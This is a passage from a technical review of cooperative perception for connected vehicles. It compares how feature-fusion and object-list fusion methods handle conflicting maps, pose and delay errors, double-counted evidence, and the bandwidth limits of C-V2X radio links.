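| Early fusion | 0.96 | – | – |
| Late fusion | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| F-Cooper | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| DiscoNet | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| AttFusion | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Lidar-only groups did best in every system that could use all three setups. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the distance information in lidar points.

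The choice of fusion method mattered most in mixed groups, where V2X-ViT scored 0.21 higher than F-Cooper. Late fusion scored just below V2X-ViT in those groups and clearly above all the feature methods in camera-only groups. Sharing object lists is therefore useful as more than a fallback, at least when the poses are accurate. With 0.4 m of position noise in the STAMP tests, late fusion among four vehicles fell to 0.617 AP@0.5, while the ego vehicle alone scored 0.874 and STAMP scored 0.909.

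A mixed group of camera and lidar vehicles always did better than a single camera vehicle, but only some systems did better than a single lidar vehicle. A vehicle with a good lidar can therefore lose accuracy by fusing features from camera vehicles.

### Vehicles compared with roadside units

In lidar tests on V2XSet, Guo and colleagues gave the ego vehicle one randomly chosen collaborator, either another vehicle or a roadside unit. Both kinds of collaborator improved performance over the ego vehicle alone. Vehicles helped more than roadside units under intermediate and late fusion, but less under early fusion.

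They suggest that features from a roadside unit's elevated view are harder to combine with a car's, and that roadside units may do better in early fusion because their sensors have a higher resolution. The first explanation doesn't account for late fusion, which combines no features. Perhaps the detector learned mostly from vehicles' scans and so produced less accurate boxes from roadside scans.

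The value of a roadside unit also depends on which other collaborators are nearby. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, found that removing the unit from the simulated V2X-Sim dataset lowered AP@0.5 by only 0.001, while removing all collaborators lowered it by 0.064. The simulated traffic is so dense that other vehicles cover most of what the unit detects. For objects more than 30 m away, the unit's contribution rose to 0.012. On DAIR-V2X, where the roadside unit is the only collaborator, adding it raised AP@0.5 for cars from 0.685 to 0.756.

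### What manufacturers would have to agree on

A common grid is the easier part. HyDRA assumes that every vehicle uses the same detection range, cell size and number of channels. The vehicles would also need a common reference height.

But the separately trained network in the HyDRA tests met all the grid requirements and was still incompatible. The meaning of the channels is harder to settle because a written specification can hardly define it. In an object list, a length in metres means the same to everyone. Song and colleagues suggest in their survey that explicit descriptions of a scene, such as a set of 3D ellipsoids, could avoid the problem. With learned features, the standard would have to include a trained network, such as HEAL's frozen fusion module and head or STAMP's protocol network. Someone would have to maintain that network, and manufacturers would need a common test to show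 that their converted maps work with it.

Every later update could break this compatibility. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, studied the problem inside a single car, where a new perception network has to work with an existing driving network. Even retraining from a different random starting point changes the features. They repair the connection with a small layer between the two networks. In its linear version, they run both perception networks on the same scenes and solve

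$$\min_{A,\,\mathbf{b}} \left\lVert Z_2 A^T + \mathbf{1}\mathbf{b} - Z_1 \right\rVert_F^2,$$

where the rows of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the old and new features and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. In their hardest test, where the new network had learned from a different dataset, a convolutional version preserved over 91% of the driving score. It took 0.91 hours to train, compared with 22.18 hours for adapting the driving network.

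A similar repair should work between vehicles. After retraining its perception network, a manufacturer using STAMP would train a new adapter and reverter, and other brands wouldn't have to change anything. With HEAL, it would train the new encoder against the same frozen parts. Replacing the shared network would be much harder, because every manufacturer would have to adapt to the new version. Cars with the old software would stay on the road for years, so newer cars would have to support both versions or send the older ones object lists.

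## How the fusion step settles disagreement

Even after the software has corrected pose and delay, the ego vehicle's map and a received map still differ in many cells. A difference may be left over from an alignment error, or the collaborator may have detected something that the ego vehicle can't.

In this example, a high value in one channel indicates an object. Cell A is behind the parked truck, where only the collaborator detects the pedestrian. Cell B is on open road in full view of the ego vehicle. A car was there when the collaborator scanned the street but has since driven away. In both cells, the ego vehicle's value is 0 and the collaborator's is 0.8.

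The fused map should keep the pedestrian in cell A and drop the ghost in cell B, but a rule that uses only these two numbers has to treat both cells alike. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the other channels, the neighbouring cells, the age of the map or whether the ego vehicle had a clear view of the place.

### Average and maximum

In their *Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Wan and colleagues list the sum, maximum and average as common rules without learned parameters. For $N$ vehicles, the average and the maximum are

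$$F' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad F' = \max_j F_j.$$

If the detection head outputs an object wherever the fused value reaches 0.5, averaging removes both the ghost and the pedestrian, because the average is 0.4 in each cell. More vehicles make this worse. If four vehicles contribute and only one detects the pedestrian, the average in cell A drops to 0.2.

Taking the maximum gives 0.8 in both cells, so both the pedestrian and the ghost remain. *F-Cooper* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses the maximum because it preserves the strongest features, has no parameters and needs almost no computation. However, it also keeps the ghosts from every vehicle that sends a map, because ten vehicles with a clear view of the empty road can't lower a false value from an eleventh.

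F-Cooper also has to handle received 3D cells that don't line up with the ego vehicle's. If the centre of a received cell falls on the boundary between two, four or eight of the ego vehicle's cells, the software fuses it with all of them. This avoids losing the feature but spreads it over more cells.

The sum is also 0.8 in both cells. It differs from the average and the maximum when both vehicles have weak evidence. Two values of 0.3 add up to 0.6, enough for a detection, while the other two rules give only 0.3.

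### Attention weights

Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *OPV2V*, introduced AttFuse because the data from different vehicles can be noisy to different degrees. It learns how much weight to give each vehicle in each cell. In the standard form of attention, the weights and the fused features are

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{C})}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m / \sqrt{C})}, \qquad \mathbf{F}'_i = \sum_j a_j \mathbf{v}_j,$$

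where the network computes $\mathbf{q}_i$ from the ego vehicle's $C$ channels in the cell, and $\mathbf{k}_j$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ from vehicle $j$'s channels in the same cell. The more strongly $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{k}_j$ match, the more weight vehicle $j$ gets.

After several convolutions, a cell's channels also contain information about its surroundings. The ego vehicle's map shows a truck near cell A and bare road around cell B. Suppose the network has learned to score the collaborator 2 points above the ego vehicle next to a truck and 2 points below it on bare road. The collaborator's weight is then 0.88 in cell A and 0.12 in cell B, which gives fused values of 0.70 and 0.10. The fused map therefore keeps the pedestrian in cell A and removes the ghost in cell B.

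If the ego vehicle's channels contain no such clues, attention has little basis for weighting the inputs differently. When the channels are all zero and the network adds no constants, all the scores are zero and attention reduces to the plain average.

*V2X-ViT* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) extends attention by learning separate weights for vehicles and roadside units. It also applies attention within each map, using windows 4, 8 and 16 cells wide, so that information from a displaced trace can reach the cells where it belongs. In one of the paper's examples, the network gave a roadside unit much more weight in areas hidden from both vehicles, which is the right behaviour for cell A.

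Several methods were tested on V2XSet, once with exact data and once with noise of 0.2 m and 0.2° plus a delay of 100 ms. Scores are given as AP@0.5 / AP@0.7.

| Method | Exact data | Noise and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ego-only | 0.606 / 0.402 | 0.606 / 0.402 |
| Late fusion | 0.727 / 0.620 | 0.549 / 0.307 |
| Early fusion | 0.819 / 0.710 | 0.720 / 0.384 |
| F-Cooper (maximum) | 0.840 / 0.680 | 0.715 / 0.469 |
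| AttFuse (attention) | 0.807 / 0.664 | 0.709 / 0.487 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.882 / 0.712 | 0.836 / 0.614 |

Simple attention (AttFuse) was hardly better than the maximum (F-Cooper). With noise and delay, AttFuse scored 0.018 higher at AP@0.7 and 0.006 lower at AP@0.5. V2X-ViT did much better, and an ablation links its lead to the two extensions. Adding the windows to simple attention raised AP@0.7 from 0.478 to 0.519. A learned weighting of the window sizes raised it to 0.548, and separate weights for vehicles and roadside units raised it to 0.601. But Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned V2X-ViT on this noise and delay, so the result mainly shows how it handles errors it was trained on.

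### Errors absent from training

If every pose in the training data is exact and every message is on time, a strong trace that appears only in the collaborator's map almost always belongs to a real hidden object, so giving the collaborator a high weight there is correct. On the road, the network also gives the collaborator a high weight in cell B, and the fused value is 0.70 in both cells. The weights don't show whether the situation is new to the network, because they add up to 1 either way. The dark camera images in RCP-Bench had a similar effect, and every feature-fusion method fell below the ego-only baseline.

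Training with a little pose noise seems to help a lot. In the CoAlign tests by Lu and colleagues, where every model had trained with some, AttFuse lost only 0.062 AP@0.7 on OPV2V at the highest noise level, compared with 0.226 for F-Cooper. This fits the idea that learned weights, unlike a fixed maximum, can adapt to misalignment. On the real recordings of DAIR-V2X, however, AttFuse lost 0.015 and F-Cooper lost 0.021, and both ended at 0.538.

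### Fusing at several resolutions

CoAlign fuses the maps at their original resolution and again at coarser ones:

$$\mathbf{F}_j^{(\ell+1)} = g_\ell\big(\mathbf{F}_j^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{F}'^{(\ell)} = \text{Fuse}\big(\{\mathbf{F}_j^{(\ell)}\}_j\big).$$

Each layer $g_\ell$ halves the resolution, and Fuse is an attention step across the vehicles. The network enlarges the coarse results to the original size and stacks them with the fine result.

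The effect on cell B depends on how far the car has moved. At a quarter of the resolution, cells are 1.6 m wide. If the car has moved 0.8 m, or two full-resolution cells, its old and new positions share a coarse cell about half the time. When they do, both coarse maps show a car there, and the ego vehicle's fine map can supply its exact position. If the car has moved 5.6 m, the traces are 3.5 coarse cells apart and the ghost remains. The coarser maps don't change the result for cell A, because the ego vehicle has no trace of the pedestrian at any resolution.

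In the CoAlign ablation on OPV2V, without pose correction, multi-resolution fusion scored higher than single-resolution fusion at every noise level. But its lead shrank from 0.090 AP@0.7 with exact poses to 0.011 with noise of 0.6 m and 0.6°. Most of the benefit therefore came from better detection when poses were accurate rather than from tolerance of pose errors.

### Weights from point density

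Many methods weight each cell by the sender's detection confidence. *UECP* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this fails. If several vehicles each have weak evidence of the same object, all of them get low weights and the object goes undetected. If one vehicle makes a false detection with high confidence, that detection gets the most weight.

UECP instead estimates how well each vehicle's lidar covered each cell. A small network learns to predict an uncertainty $U_j$ between 0 and 1 from the feature map. Its training target is 1 minus the normalised number of lidar points in the cell. Leaving out a tiny constant and some smoothing, the fusion weights are

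$$\lambda_j = \frac{(1-U_j)\,v_j}{\sum_m (1-U_m)\,v_m},$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the cell lies within vehicle $j$'s field of view and 0 otherwise. The network adds the weighted sum to the ego vehicle's own features as a correction, so the ego vehicle's evidence remains the starting point.

In cell A, the ego vehicle has no lidar points and its uncertainty is 1, so the collaborator gets all the weight and the weighted sum is 0.8. In cell B, both vehicles may have plenty of points, the ego vehicle from the road surface and the collaborator from the car that was there earlier. If their uncertainties are equal, the sum is 0.4. Point density therefore helps keep the hidden pedestrian but does less to suppress the ghost, because it measures how well a sensor covered a place during the scan, not whether the scene has changed since or whether the pose was right.

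On DAIR-V2X, the same network scored 0.776 AP@0.5 with the uncertainty map, 0.736 with a confidence map and 0.726 with neither. The weighted sum also scored slightly higher than the maximum (0.760) and the mean (0.751). Yang and colleagues added the uncertainty map to two existing methods, which raised AP@0.7 from 0.556 to 0.589 for HEAL and from 0.489 to 0.547 for Where2comm.

UECP's comparison on V2V4Real is harder to interpret. F-Cooper, AttFuse, V2VNet and V2X-ViT all scored below the ego-only baseline of 0.440 AP@0.5, with V2X-ViT lowest at 0.372. In the CoAnchor tests on the same dataset, however, V2X-ViT scored 0.783 without added errors, well above the baselines in those tests. UECP scored 0.634, a clear gain over the ego vehicle alone, but its lead over the other methods probably depends a great deal on how well they were trained.

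### Treating disagreement as a warning

The reliability map that Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CoDS*, propose starts from the disagreement itself. For each channel in a cell, the software calculates the variance across the vehicles. It combines the variances into one number $\varphi$, the length of the vector they form, and sets the reliability to

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + \varphi}.$$

If a channel has values of 0 and 0.8, its variance is 0.16. If all 64 channels differ by this much, $\varphi$ is 1.28 and $R$ is 0.44, for both the hidden pedestrian and the ghost. In an example with pose noise of 2 m and 2°, low values of $R$ cluster where there are many vehicles. Wang and colleagues attribute this to misalignment, but differences in viewpoint also change the features most at vehicles.

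CoDS passes the reliability map to a network that chooses between three ways of processing each cell, rather than simply discarding cells with low reliability, so training can partly make up for the ambiguity. In an ablation on OPV2V, adding the map raised AP@0.5 from 0.926 to 0.936 but lowered AP@0.7 from 0.860 to 0.857.

With random delays of up to 500 ms, CoDS lost 0.368 AP@0.7, slightly more than the 0.364 lost by AttFuse, the method it is built on. At this stricter threshold, the result contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that CoDS loses accuracy more gradually than other methods as delay grows. CoDS scored higher throughout because it started higher, helped by training the network to recognise roads and lanes as well as vehicles.

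### EgoRefine's gate

EgoRefine, from October 2026, tries to work out why two maps differ. It first aligns the collaborator's old map with the present by predicting where objects have moved. This step leaves two clues about how well the alignment went:

- $D = |T_e - T_c|$ is the difference between the trajectory fields (object paths and directions of movement) that the network predicts from the ego vehicle's and the collaborator's features.
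- $M$ is the average size of the last adjustment that the network made to the predicted movement. A large adjustment suggests that the first prediction was poor.

The network then computes a gate $G$ between 0 and 1 for every cell:

$$Z = \phi_r\big([F_e,\, F_c,\, |F_e - F_c|]\big), \qquad [\gamma, \beta] = \phi_c\big([D, M]\big),$$

$$G = \sigma\big(\phi_g(Z \odot (1+\gamma) + \beta)\big).$$

$F_e$ and $F_c$ are the aligned features of the ego vehicle and the collaborator, each $\phi$ is a small convolutional network, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. $Z$ describes how the two sets of features relate, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ change how the network uses that relation. The same feature difference can therefore produce different gates, depending on how accurate the alignment is. The network multiplies the ego vehicle's features by the gate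 $G$ and the collaborator's by $1-G$, then combines them with two more convolutional layers.

If the gate is 0.1 in cell A and 0.9 in cell B, the collaborator's value becomes 0.72 for the pedestrian and 0.08 for the ghost. The clues don't guarantee this result. The two trajectory fields give different positions for the car in cell B, but they also differ in cell A, because the ego vehicle's field has no path for a pedestrian the vehicle can't detect. The network has to learn to distinguish two conflicting paths from one missing path without labels for either case, using only the final detection error.

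The table gives AP@0.5 / AP@0.7 on the two real datasets. All the AttFuse and ego-only scores come from the TraF-Align paper.

| Dataset | Method | No added delay | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real | Ego-only | 0.488 / 0.305 | 0.488 / 0.305 | 0.488 / 0.305 | 0.488 / 0.305 |
| | AttFuse | 0.638 / 0.333 | 0.592 / 0.274 | 0.556 / 0.260 | 0.517 / 0.251 |
| | EgoRefine | 0.762 / 0.475 | 0.744 / 0.432 | 0.729 / 0.429 | 0.712 / 0.418 |
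| V2X-Seq | Ego-only | 0.513 / 0.405 | 0.513 / 0.405 | 0.513 / 0.405 | 0.513 / 0.405 |
| | AttFuse | 0.689 / 0.497 | 0.658 / 0.458 | 0.630 / 0.442 | 0.602 / 0.425 |
| | EgoRefine | 0.785 / 0.613 | 0.755 / 0.562 | 0.743 / 0.552 | 0.727 / 0.544 |

EgoRefine stayed well above the ego-only baseline at every delay, whereas on V2V4Real a single frame of delay dropped AttFuse below that baseline at AP@0.7. Most of EgoRefine's improvement comes from better alignment rather than from the gate. On V2X-Seq, the new alignment step raised TraF-Align's scores by an average of 0.014 AP@0.5 and 0.018 AP@0.7, and the gate added another 0.002 and 0.007. Kong and colleagues trained the network on random delays between 0 and 400 ms, the same range as in the test, and added no pose noise in training or testing.

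They caution that the gate is a learned preference, not a calibrated probability. A gate of 0.2 doesn't mean that the collaborator is right 80% of the time. Later layers can also amplify what the gate has weakened. Other software in the vehicle therefore shouldn't use the gate to estimate how likely a detection is to be real.

### Weighing two positions of the same car

With object lists, both sides can state their uncertainty in metres. Suppose the ego vehicle places a car 20.0 m ahead with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and a collaborator places it at 21.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each position by the inverse of its variance:

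$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_e/\sigma_e^2 + x_c/\sigma_c^2}{1/\sigma_e^2 + 1/\sigma_c^2}.$$

This gives 21.1 m with a standard deviation of 0.26 m. The result is close to the collaborator's position because its stated error is smaller.

But the 0.3 m may describe only the collaborator's measurement of the car relative to itself. If the relative pose of the two vehicles adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 m, the collaborator's variance rises from 0.09 to 1.09 m². The fused estimate then moves to 20.3 m, with a standard deviation of 0.45 m, only slightly better than the ego vehicle's own 0.5 m.

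Before combining the positions, the software has to decide whether they belong to the same car. A gate at the 95% level accepts the pair if

$$d^2 = \frac{(x_e - x_c)^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_c^2} \le 3.84.$$

Leaving out the pose error gives $d^2$ = 2.25/0.34 = 6.6, and the gate rejects the pair. The ego vehicle then lists two cars 1.5 m apart, at least one of which is a ghost. Including the pose error gives $d^2$ = 2.25/1.34 = 1.7, and the gate accepts the pair. Li and colleagues describe how CoAnchor applies the same kind of test when it uses the ego vehicle's current detections to filter out old or displaced objects.

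Stating larger errors widens the gate, and a gate that accepts differences of up to 2.3 m instead of 1.1 m can merge two cyclists riding 2 m apart. Even with correct variances, a 95% gate rejects one in twenty correct pairs. A pose error shifts all the objects in a message together, so estimating the shift from several objects is better than treating it as a separate random error for each one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

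Inverse-variance weighting assumes that errors are independent, but errors in received data often aren't. As Mohammadisarab and colleagues note, a sender's object list may itself be the result of fusion. Suppose a second collaborator has no view of the car and passes on the first collaborator's position for it as its own. The ego vehicle now has two reports of 21.5 m ± 0.3 m, both from a single measurement. The formula for independent errors gives 21.3 m ± 0.20 m instead of the correct 21.1 m ± 0.26 m.

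The effect grows if vehicles fuse each other's lists and send the results back, because the estimate then appears more and more certain without any new evidence. After ten copies of the same measurement are fused, the standard deviation appears to be 0.09 m, although it is really still 0.3 m.

Covariance intersection avoids this. It combines two positions $\mathbf{x}_1$ and $\mathbf{x}_2$ with covariance matrices $P_1$ and $P_2$ as

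$$P^{-1} = \omega P_1^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_2^{-1}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = P\big(\omega P_1^{-1}\mathbf{x}_1 + (1-\omega)P_2^{-1}\mathbf{x}_2\big),$$

and chooses $\omega$ between 0 and 1 so that the resulting uncertainty is as small as possible. Because the two weights add up to 1, copies of the same report can't make the result more certain.

The drawback of covariance intersection is that it gains less from evidence that really is independent. In one dimension, it selects the more precise source. For the car ahead, it selects the collaborator's 21.5 m before the pose error is included and the ego vehicle's 20.0 m afterwards. In two dimensions, it can still combine the strengths of both sources. If one vehicle locates a car to within 0.2 m lengthwise and 1 m crosswise, and another does the reverse, covariance intersection gives 0.28 m in both directions, while the formula for independent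 errors would give 0.20 m.

Covariance intersection can still produce a wrong result that looks precise if a sender understates its error or the software has matched detections of two different cars.

### Two simulations with received object lists

Two studies by the same group, both posted in July 2026, simulate vehicles that fuse received object lists with their own detections. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025) varies the share of connected vehicles from 0 to 100%. The second study, already cited for its 98% awareness in the error-free case, fixes the share at 50% and adds one source of error at a time.

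The set-up is otherwise nearly the same. Both studies use a 5 km highway with 60 vehicles per kilometre and average their results over more than 1,000 runs of 10 s. Every vehicle has five sensors with a range of 200 m, and connected vehicles send all their detected objects ten times a second. The software groups positions by distance, with at most one from each sensor or sender in a group, and combines the positions in each group by covariance intersection. Both studies assume the data are already aligned in time.

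For an object 50 m away, the sensing noise has a standard deviation of 5 cm at the low level and 2.5 m at the high level. The high level is far worse than the noise of a working lidar. The senders' satellite-based positions are off by 0.5 m or 2 m in the first study and by 2 m in the second. An object counts as detected if its estimated position is within 5 m of the true one. This criterion is loose because a car's box shifted by 5 m no longer overlaps the true box.

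By this measure, fusion always helped to find vehicles. In the second study, high sensing noise lowered awareness within 50 m from 71% to 50% for the ego vehicle alone, and from 98% to about 75% with received data. Lost messages made little difference at short range. At 500 m, where only 35% of messages arrived, they lowered awareness by 8 points, because an average of 3.4 connected vehicles detected each object. Satellite errors lowered it by about another 3 points.

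In the first study, when noise was low, connecting 30% of vehicles was enough to detect over 88% of vehicles up to 300 m away, and connecting 50% raised this to over 97%. When sensing noise was high, awareness peaked at about 80%, even with every vehicle connected.

Fusion made positions close to the ego vehicle less accurate. For correctly detected vehicles within 50 m, the position error grew with the share of connected vehicles at every noise level. The error stayed below 1 m when both kinds of noise were low. When both were high, the median was below 2 m, but the worst 5% of errors exceeded 4 m. A likely reason is that the covariances came from filters that track objects relative to the sender, so they presumably left out the error in the sender's own position. Covariance intersection would then give the received positions too much weight.

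In the second study, satellite positioning errors added an average of one ghost, or false vehicle, to each 50 m band of distance, even with low sensing noise. High sensing noise added about four. Each band covers 50 m of road ahead and 50 m behind, so it contains about six real vehicles at this traffic density.

Ghosts appeared even when sensing noise and satellite errors were both low. Mohammadisarab and colleagues attribute some of them to the rule of one position per sender. Once the software has matched one of a sender's objects to an onboard detection, it can't add a second, nearby object from the same sender to that group, so the leftover object becomes a ghost. All the ghosts in this low-error setting were within range of the ego vehicle's own sensors. A larger share of connected vehicles added few ghosts when sensing noise was low but many when it was high, especially when satellite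 errors were also large.

### Falling back on the ego vehicle's own sensors

If the received data seem unreliable, the ego vehicle can ignore them and use only its own detections. This would often be better by the usual scores. In the CoAlign tests, the ego vehicle alone scored 0.730 AP@0.7, while uncorrected late fusion scored 0.907 with exact poses but only 0.490 with pose noise of 0.2 m and 0.2°.

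Whether cooperation helps can depend on the AP threshold. In the V2XSet tests with noise and delay, early fusion scored below the ego vehicle alone at AP@0.7 (0.384 against 0.402) but well above it at AP@0.5 (0.720 against 0.606). A vehicle that switched cooperation off because of the AP@0.7 result would place its boxes slightly better but miss many more objects. It would also miss the pedestrian behind the truck, for whom a position that is 0.6 m off is more useful than none.

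The ego vehicle can't check such hidden objects itself, but it can compare the rest of the message with its own detections. If three parked cars in the message line up with the ego vehicle's boxes, the relative pose is probably good, and so, probably, is the pedestrian's position at the time of the scan. But parked cars would line up however late the message arrived, so the pedestrian may have moved since the scan. A detection from a second collaborator would be better evidence, provided it saw the pedestrian itself and isn't repeating the first one's report.

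A less drastic fallback is to decide place by place. Where the ego vehicle has a clear view, it could keep its own detections and ignore conflicting ones. Where its view is blocked, it could accept received objects with a larger stated error. In the two-cell example, this keeps the pedestrian and drops the ghost. It could also prevent many of the ghosts in the highway simulations, which were most common within range of the ego vehicle's sensors, though ghosts in hidden areas would remain. The software would need a reliable record of which areas the sensors have observed, which a PointPillars map doesn't contain.

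Any fallback that discards the collaborators' boxes assumes that the ego vehicle's sensors are working. If the ego cameras are dark, as in RCP-Bench, it would discard those boxes when the ego vehicle needs them most.

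## What the radio link can carry

The corrections described so far begin when a message arrives. Larger messages take longer to transmit, and traffic keeps moving in the meantime, so how outdated a message is on arrival depends largely on its size.

### From message size to misplaced cars

A BEV map of 200 by 200 cells, each 0.4 m wide, covers an area of 80 m by 80 m. With 64 channels per cell and 4 bytes per number, its size is

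$$200 \times 200 \times 64 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 10.24 \text{ MB}.$$

Wu and colleagues report a C-V2X case in which 178.5 KB takes 893 ms to arrive, a rate of 1.6 Mbps. At that rate the map would take 51 s, and a car at 15 m/s would drive 768 m in that time. Storing each number in 2 bytes would halve the time to 26 s. *Assemble the Puzzle* (Wang, Waqar and colleagues, 2025) cites 27 Mbps as the theoretical maximum of a V2X link, at which the full-size map would still take 3 s.

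For a message of $S$ bytes and a rate of $R$ bits per second, an object with speed $v$ moves

$$s = v\,\frac{8S}{R}$$

during the transmission. At 15 m/s and 1.6 Mbps, every 10 KB adds 50 ms and 0.75 m. If only the collaborator detects a car and nothing corrects the delay, a message of just over 10 KB is enough to lower the car's IoU to 0.7. In the 0.1 s between two frames, the link carries 20 KB, so the uncompressed map is 512 times too large.

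### Measurements with commercial radios

Wu and colleagues equipped three cars and a roadside unit with commercial C-V2X radios. They sent the data in 2,100-byte packets, one every millisecond. The table gives the total data per frame from three collaborators, the time it takes to arrive, and the accuracy as AP@0.5 / AP@0.7. V2VAM is an attention-based method designed for lossy links.

| Method | Data | Latency | Unlimited link | C-V2X |
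|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107.4 s | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.23 / 0.13 |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 MB | 12.4 s | 0.75 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.32 |
| V2VAM | 1.27 MB | 11.3 s | 0.78 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.34 |
| ERMVP | 1.04 MB | 5.2 s | 0.81 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.36 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.01 MB | 10.0 s | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| CoSDH | 178.5 KB | 0.89 s | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.41 |

CoSDH had the lowest AP@0.5 without a bandwidth limit and the highest with one. Over C-V2X, V2VNet's AP@0.5 fell from 0.33 with only the roadside unit to 0.23 with all three collaborators. On an unlimited link, the same change raised it from 0.42 to 0.75.

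With messages ten seconds old, all six methods still scored above a single car with a PointPillars detector, which reached 0.18 to 0.20 AP@0.5. Messages this old can still help because parked cars have not moved. *Fresh, Not Full* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2026) reports that 72% of the labelled objects in two test scenes from the same dataset moved at less than 2 m/s. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Wang and colleagues measured a single-car baseline of 0.407 AP@0.5 on this dataset, about twice as high.

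The latencies also correspond to different rates, such as 0.8 Mbps for V2X-ViT and 2.2 Mbps for V2VNet. Only CoSDH and ERMVP match 1.6 Mbps, and their latencies grow exactly in proportion to the number of collaborators, which suggests that Wu and colleagues calculated them from a fixed rate. In the recorded link data, Wang and colleagues found a mean of only 0.71 Mbps per link while all four participants were transmitting. At that rate, the 10.24 MB map would take almost two minutes to send.

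### Lost packets

Large messages are also more vulnerable to packet loss. One collaborator's CoSDH message of 59.5 KB fills 29 packets. If each packet has an independent 10% chance of being lost and the radio doesn't resend any, all 29 arrive only 5% of the time. A 2 KB message fits in one packet and arrives 90% of the time. Resending lost packets helps but adds delay and channel traffic.

Real packet losses aren't independent. *Environmental and Safety Impacts of Vehicle-to-Everything Enabled Applications* (2022) describes a study in which C-V2X delivered a high share of packets but lost others in bursts. The study attributed the bursts to the scheduling algorithm and to the fact that a radio can't receive while it transmits. If messages are sent ten times per second and a burst removes three in a row, the ego vehicle's latest map is 300 ms older than usual. A test that deletes packets at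 random rarely produces such gaps.

Packet loss and latency can lower detection accuracy even when the data fits within the link's capacity. Wu and colleagues found this when vehicles sent only thinned-out lidar points from inside the ground-truth boxes. *A survey on road safety and traffic efficiency vehicular applications* (2024) describes an earlier road test in which a car drove automatically with the help of another vehicle's sensor data. Lost packets and computing delays made this safe only at very low speeds.

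### One radio generation at one site

The radios in CooperScene use LTE-based C-V2X, as defined in Release 14 of the mobile phone standards, on a 20 MHz channel. Newer 5G radios may carry more, but these measurements can't show how much.

The recordings include only one instrumented intersection and never more than four radios. In dense traffic, many more vehicles would share the channel, and Wang and colleagues point out that congestion control in C-V2X then lowers each vehicle's rate. Buildings and distance also affect the rate, and the dataset doesn't include signal strength or the radio's scheduling decisions, which would help to predict the rate at another site. The accuracy figures in the table are therefore specific to this setting. The need to compress depends much less on the setting, since an uncompressed map is too large for even the ideal 27 Mbps link.

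### Choosing cells by confidence or demand

Most cells in a BEV map contain no object, so a collaborator can leave many of them out. *Where2comm* (2022) computes a confidence map that estimates how likely each cell is to contain an object, and the collaborator sends only the features of cells with high confidence. In later rounds of communication, the ego vehicle also sends a request map that marks where it needs information, which should include the area behind the truck.

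If only 1% of the cells in the 200 by 200 map pass the threshold, 400 cells remain. At 256 bytes each, they total 102 KB, which still takes half a second to send at 1.6 Mbps. The saving also depends on the threshold. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CooperScene, Where2comm sent 4.47 MB per vehicle per frame, almost as much as a complete map.

In CoSDH, the sender transmits the cells that it can supply and the receiver lacks. The sender's confidence map determines the first, and the receiver's request map marks the second. The sender also transmits detected boxes, which the receiver merges with those from the fused map.

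Requests save data, but the ego vehicle has to transmit its request before the collaborator can answer, and each transmission may have to wait for a free slot. A request also applies to only one receiver. If five vehicles ask for different cells, the collaborator has to answer five requests, although a single broadcast could reach them all.

### Sending codes instead of features

A codebook reduces the size of each cell. Sender and receiver store the same list of typical feature vectors $\mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_K$, which they learned in training. For a cell with features $\mathbf{f}$, the sender transmits only the number of the closest entry:

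$$k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert \mathbf{f} - \mathbf{e}_k \rVert^2.$$

Sending each cell as the index of one of 64 stored patterns takes 6 bits, compared with 2,048 bits for 64 channels of 4 bytes. The whole 200 by 200 map shrinks to 30 KB, which takes 150 ms to send at 1.6 Mbps. But the receiver gets only the nearest of the 64 patterns for each cell, so small differences between cells disappear.

A residual codebook recovers some of this detail by encoding the remaining error with a second code, then a third. CodeFilling, a 2024 method, combines such a codebook with cell selection and uses 36 bits per cell. For the 400 selected cells, the codes take 1.8 KB and the cells' positions take 0.8 KB, which the link carries in 13 ms altogether. In CodeFilling's published design, however, every vehicle also broadcasts a score for every cell so that other vehicles can work out what is missing. Wang and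 colleagues calculate that these scores alone take 70 KB on CooperScene at 2 bytes each.

Vehicles from different makers would have to agree on the codebook as well as on the feature format behind it.

### A coarse map with detailed patches

When the sender leaves out cells, the ego vehicle again cannot tell empty space from unobserved space, and may read a missing cell as empty road. In *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (Yazgan, Mueller and Zoellner, 2026), the sender avoids this by always transmitting a coarse version of the whole map and using the remaining bytes for detailed patches.

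On DAIR-V2X, the feature map has 48 by 128 cells and the codebook has 64 entries. The coarse version of the map has a quarter of the resolution in each direction and takes 288 bytes. A detailed patch covers 16 by 16 cells and takes 198 bytes, including its position. A limit of 2 KB leaves room for the coarse version and eight of the 24 patches. Together they take up 1.87 KB, which takes about 9 ms to send at 1.6 Mbps.

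To choose the patches, the sender scores each one by

$$\beta = \psi\,\big(0.5 + 0.5\,g\big).$$

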